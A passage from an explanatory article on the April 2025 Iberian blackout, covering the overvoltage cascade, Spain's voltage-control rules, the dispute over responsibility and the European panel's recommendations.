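| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large solar and wind plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Smaller plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
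| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France disconnect |
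| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, the panel's co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz put the point of no return at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the transformer disconnected. By then, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, equal to about a tenth of its load. That led to the loss of all load in both Spain and Portugal, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively.

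The generators disconnected because high voltage can damage their equipment. This was fail-safe for each plant, but it harmed the grid. A disconnected plant no longer absorbed reactive power or loaded the lines, so the voltage rose further and made other plants disconnect.

A simple model shows how such a loop becomes a cliff edge. Suppose that every megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect another *g* megawatts. An initial loss *L* then grows to

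L (1 + g + g² + …) = L / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

With *g* = 0.5, the total loss is twice the initial loss, and with *g* = 0.9 it is ten times the initial loss. When *g* reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the cascade stops only when nothing is left to disconnect. The three large losses in Spain were successively larger, as they would be with *g* above 1. This pattern is only suggestive, because the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected.

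### Why the voltage had so little room

*g* depends on how many plants disconnect at nearly the same voltage and on how much absorption is lost when they do. Spanish practice was unfavourable on both counts.

Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV grid to rise to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants therefore had no margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which they could disconnect, and others had 5 kV. With a limit of 420 kV, those margins would have been 15 and 20 kV.

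Some plants disconnected even earlier. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Many solar and wind plants connect through shared substations at a lower voltage, and EPRI observes that a fast change on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage on the lower side. The panel also found that protection at some plants was set below the required threshold. Some relays had no time delay, so a brief spike was enough to trip them.

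The transmission grid could therefore stay within its limits while generators behind it disconnected. A fault model that covered only the main lines did not include the place where the protection acted.

Spain's solar and wind plants also had to operate at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 megavars for every 100 MW it produces. If its output halves, so does its absorption, even if the voltage is already too high. At that rate, the three large disconnections would have removed about 400 megavars of absorption. The electronics in these plants can instead adjust reactive power to the voltage, as Portugal requires of plants above 1 MW. Portugal had no generator disconnections until 12:33:18, when the rise in voltage spread from Spain.

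The shunt reactors could have absorbed more, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. In France, about half of such equipment switches automatically. EPRI describes a 2022 fault in Sweden in which 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse.

Several traditional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required. Those rules did not specify how fast the stations had to respond, and they faced no financial penalty for falling short.

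Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to the panel's simulations. Additional *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. People often propose more inertia for grids with many solar and wind plants, but it addresses a different fault from the one that caused this blackout.

### What load shedding did to the voltage

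Load-shedding relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too low. The frequency fell sharply only at 12:33:19, a second after the cascade had become irreversible, so the relays acted too late to prevent it. They also could not stop it once it had begun, because generators were disconnecting in response to high voltage, and disconnecting customers did not lower the voltage.

Load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers removes motors that absorb reactive power and reduces the flow on the lines, both of which raise the voltage. EPRI makes this point about grids in general, in a section that does not discuss the Iberian event. Bialek writes that load shedding did worsen the overvoltage that day, but adds that the investigation found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

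The panel's simplified diagram of causes includes a "further loss of reactive power absorption" by both load and generators during the final collapse. This fits Bialek's account but does not show how much of the loss came from load shedding. At most, this evidence suggests that load shedding probably aggravated a collapse that was already under way. The grid would have collapsed without it.

The relays did the same thing in 2021 and 2025, but with opposite results, because load shedding has its own fault model. The model has three assumptions: the grid is short of power, the voltage can tolerate the loss of load, and the disconnected lines are consuming power. A neighbourhood with many rooftop solar panels may be sending power to the grid, and disconnecting it then makes the shortage worse. EPRI reports that schemes around the world have shown a trend over the past five years of disconnecting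 less load than expected in major events.

Another protective setting counteracted the relays. The operators had fixed the flow on the direct-current link to France to damp the oscillations, so the link kept exporting power while relays were disconnecting Spanish customers because supply was short.

Even the European scale for classifying grid incidents did not count the overvoltage behind the blackout as a voltage violation. The scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced on the Spanish blog gruizlegal (2026).

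The protection on the lines to France did limit the damage by disconnecting them once Iberia had fallen out of step. Apart from a brief disturbance in south-western France, the rest of Europe was unaffected. As in the Valencia building, the damage stopped at the break, but everything on the near side was lost.

Restoring the supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A power station normally needs electricity to start, so crews began with power from France and Morocco and with a few stations that can start unaided. Several attempts to rebuild the grid from local stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

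### How unexpected the fault was

Red Eléctrica says that several factors combined to take the event beyond the N-1 rule. That is accurate, but the sequence also shows a weakness in a rule that counts lost elements. Much of the early rise in voltage came from plants following their schedules and from small units dropping out, neither of which is the loss of a large element. The first large disconnection was a single transformer, the kind of loss the rule covers, but the voltage was already rising by then.

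ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Engineers had long treated low voltage as the main danger, and Bialek notes that high voltage had received much less research. But high voltage was already familiar in Spain. In an analysis for Comillas university in Madrid, Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren describe abnormal voltages that disconnected ten railway substations and an oil refinery in Cartagena on 22 April, six days before the blackout.

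Another warning came on the day itself. Between 11:04 and 11:09, the voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kV, and railway transformers at two sites in Zaragoza disconnected. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what happened elsewhere, though it attributes the disconnections to the transformers' owner adjusting them too slowly. So this kind of fault was known, but nobody had a plan for it spreading from one plant to the next across a whole country.

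North Macedonia lost power early on a Sunday morning in May 2025, about three weeks after the Iberian collapse. Balkan Green Energy News reports that an 18-member European panel, in its final report of April 2026, attributed this blackout to overvoltage too. North Macedonia's grid is far smaller than Spain's, and solar plants produce little early in the morning. Two blackouts do not establish a trend, but the second makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to Spain or to sunny afternoons.

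### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica puts most of the responsibility on the generators. It says that the traditional power stations did not control the voltage as the rules required, and that other plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) cited at least nine incorrect disconnections. The company also maintains that conditions at noon complied fully with its procedures. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that the defence systems had worked as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind.

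The large generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which draws attention to choices made by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. A unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and the next morning Red Eléctrica decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI also counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In recordings supplied by Endesa, Red Eléctrica's staff mention a shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. EPRI says it does not assign blame, but much of its evidence came from the companies that paid for the review.

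Spain's government faulted both sides. The minister, Sara Aagesen, cited insufficient voltage control and "apparently improper" disconnections, pv magazine reported. She also said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2025). In a statement carried by Strategic Energy Europe, renewable energy associations replied that the law had not allowed their plants to take part in voltage control.

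These positions are less contradictory than they sound. The grid needed to absorb more reactive power, and traditional stations that met their obligations, an extra gas plant, reactors that switched on automatically or solar plants under different rules could have done this. Each party can truthfully point to a contribution that another failed to make. The rules are also partly to blame, because they allowed the voltage to rise almost to the level at which plants disconnect and prevented solar and wind plants from responding to voltage changes.

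Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government and some experts rejected the criticism. Bialek thinks Spain added renewables faster than it adapted the control of its grid. Portugal's experience supports this view, since it also had many renewable plants but required them to help control the voltage. The comparison is imperfect because Portugal's grid is smaller and its voltage limits were tighter.

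The European panel did not assign liability. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's 49 members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator, the CNMC, but experts from unaffected grid operators led it. In April 2026 the CNMC opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, but it had not announced any results by August.

### Recommendations and changes

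The panel concluded that existing defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". It recommended that the plans detect and respond to rapid voltage changes before the standard protections fail. It also recommended that load shedding avoid lines that are sending solar power to the grid.

A defence plan for overvoltage is difficult to design because, according to EPRI, disconnecting customers and disconnecting power stations both tend to raise the voltage. Automatic equipment could instead connect reactors or start charging large batteries. In an extreme case, it could black out the affected area to save the rest of the grid, but EPRI considers this very risky and prefers permanent equipment that absorbs reactive power quickly.

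Most of the panel's other proposals aim to keep a cascade from starting:

- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV.
- Generators should adjust reactive power to the voltage wherever possible.
- Reactors should switch automatically.
- Grid operators should check the protection settings of power plants.
- Small solar installations should stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

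Adding overvoltage to the defence plan extends the list of faults it covers. Generators that respond to voltage protect more broadly because they absorb more reactive power when voltage rises, whatever the cause, much as EBR-II's core produced less power when it grew hotter. A wider voltage margin also helps whatever the cause, but it only moves the point at which plants disconnect. If the thresholds and delays were staggered, fewer plants would disconnect together, which would lower *g* and make the response more gradual.

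These measures cost less than rebuilding a grid but are not free. A solar plant at full output has no spare capacity in its electronics to supply reactive power, although most plants run below their maximum most of the time. Keeping extra gas plants running for voltage control means paying for generation that was not selected in the market. In the Endesa recordings, Red Eléctrica's staff said the market's ranking of plants by price made it harder to get more support in the south.

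The panel's recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has changed some of its rules. On 12 June 2025, it updated the operating procedure that had kept renewable plants out of voltage control. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began authorising these plants to provide voltage control, and further rules on the service followed by 2026.

Voltage control by thousands of electronic devices will also have limits. The devices' behaviour depends on software, and Bialek warns that engineers do not yet understand well how large numbers of them interact. The first oscillation on 28 April came from the controls of a single plant. If many plants adjust their reactive power at once, badly chosen settings could make them overcorrect and cause new oscillations. Operators will therefore have to test the plants together as well as individually.
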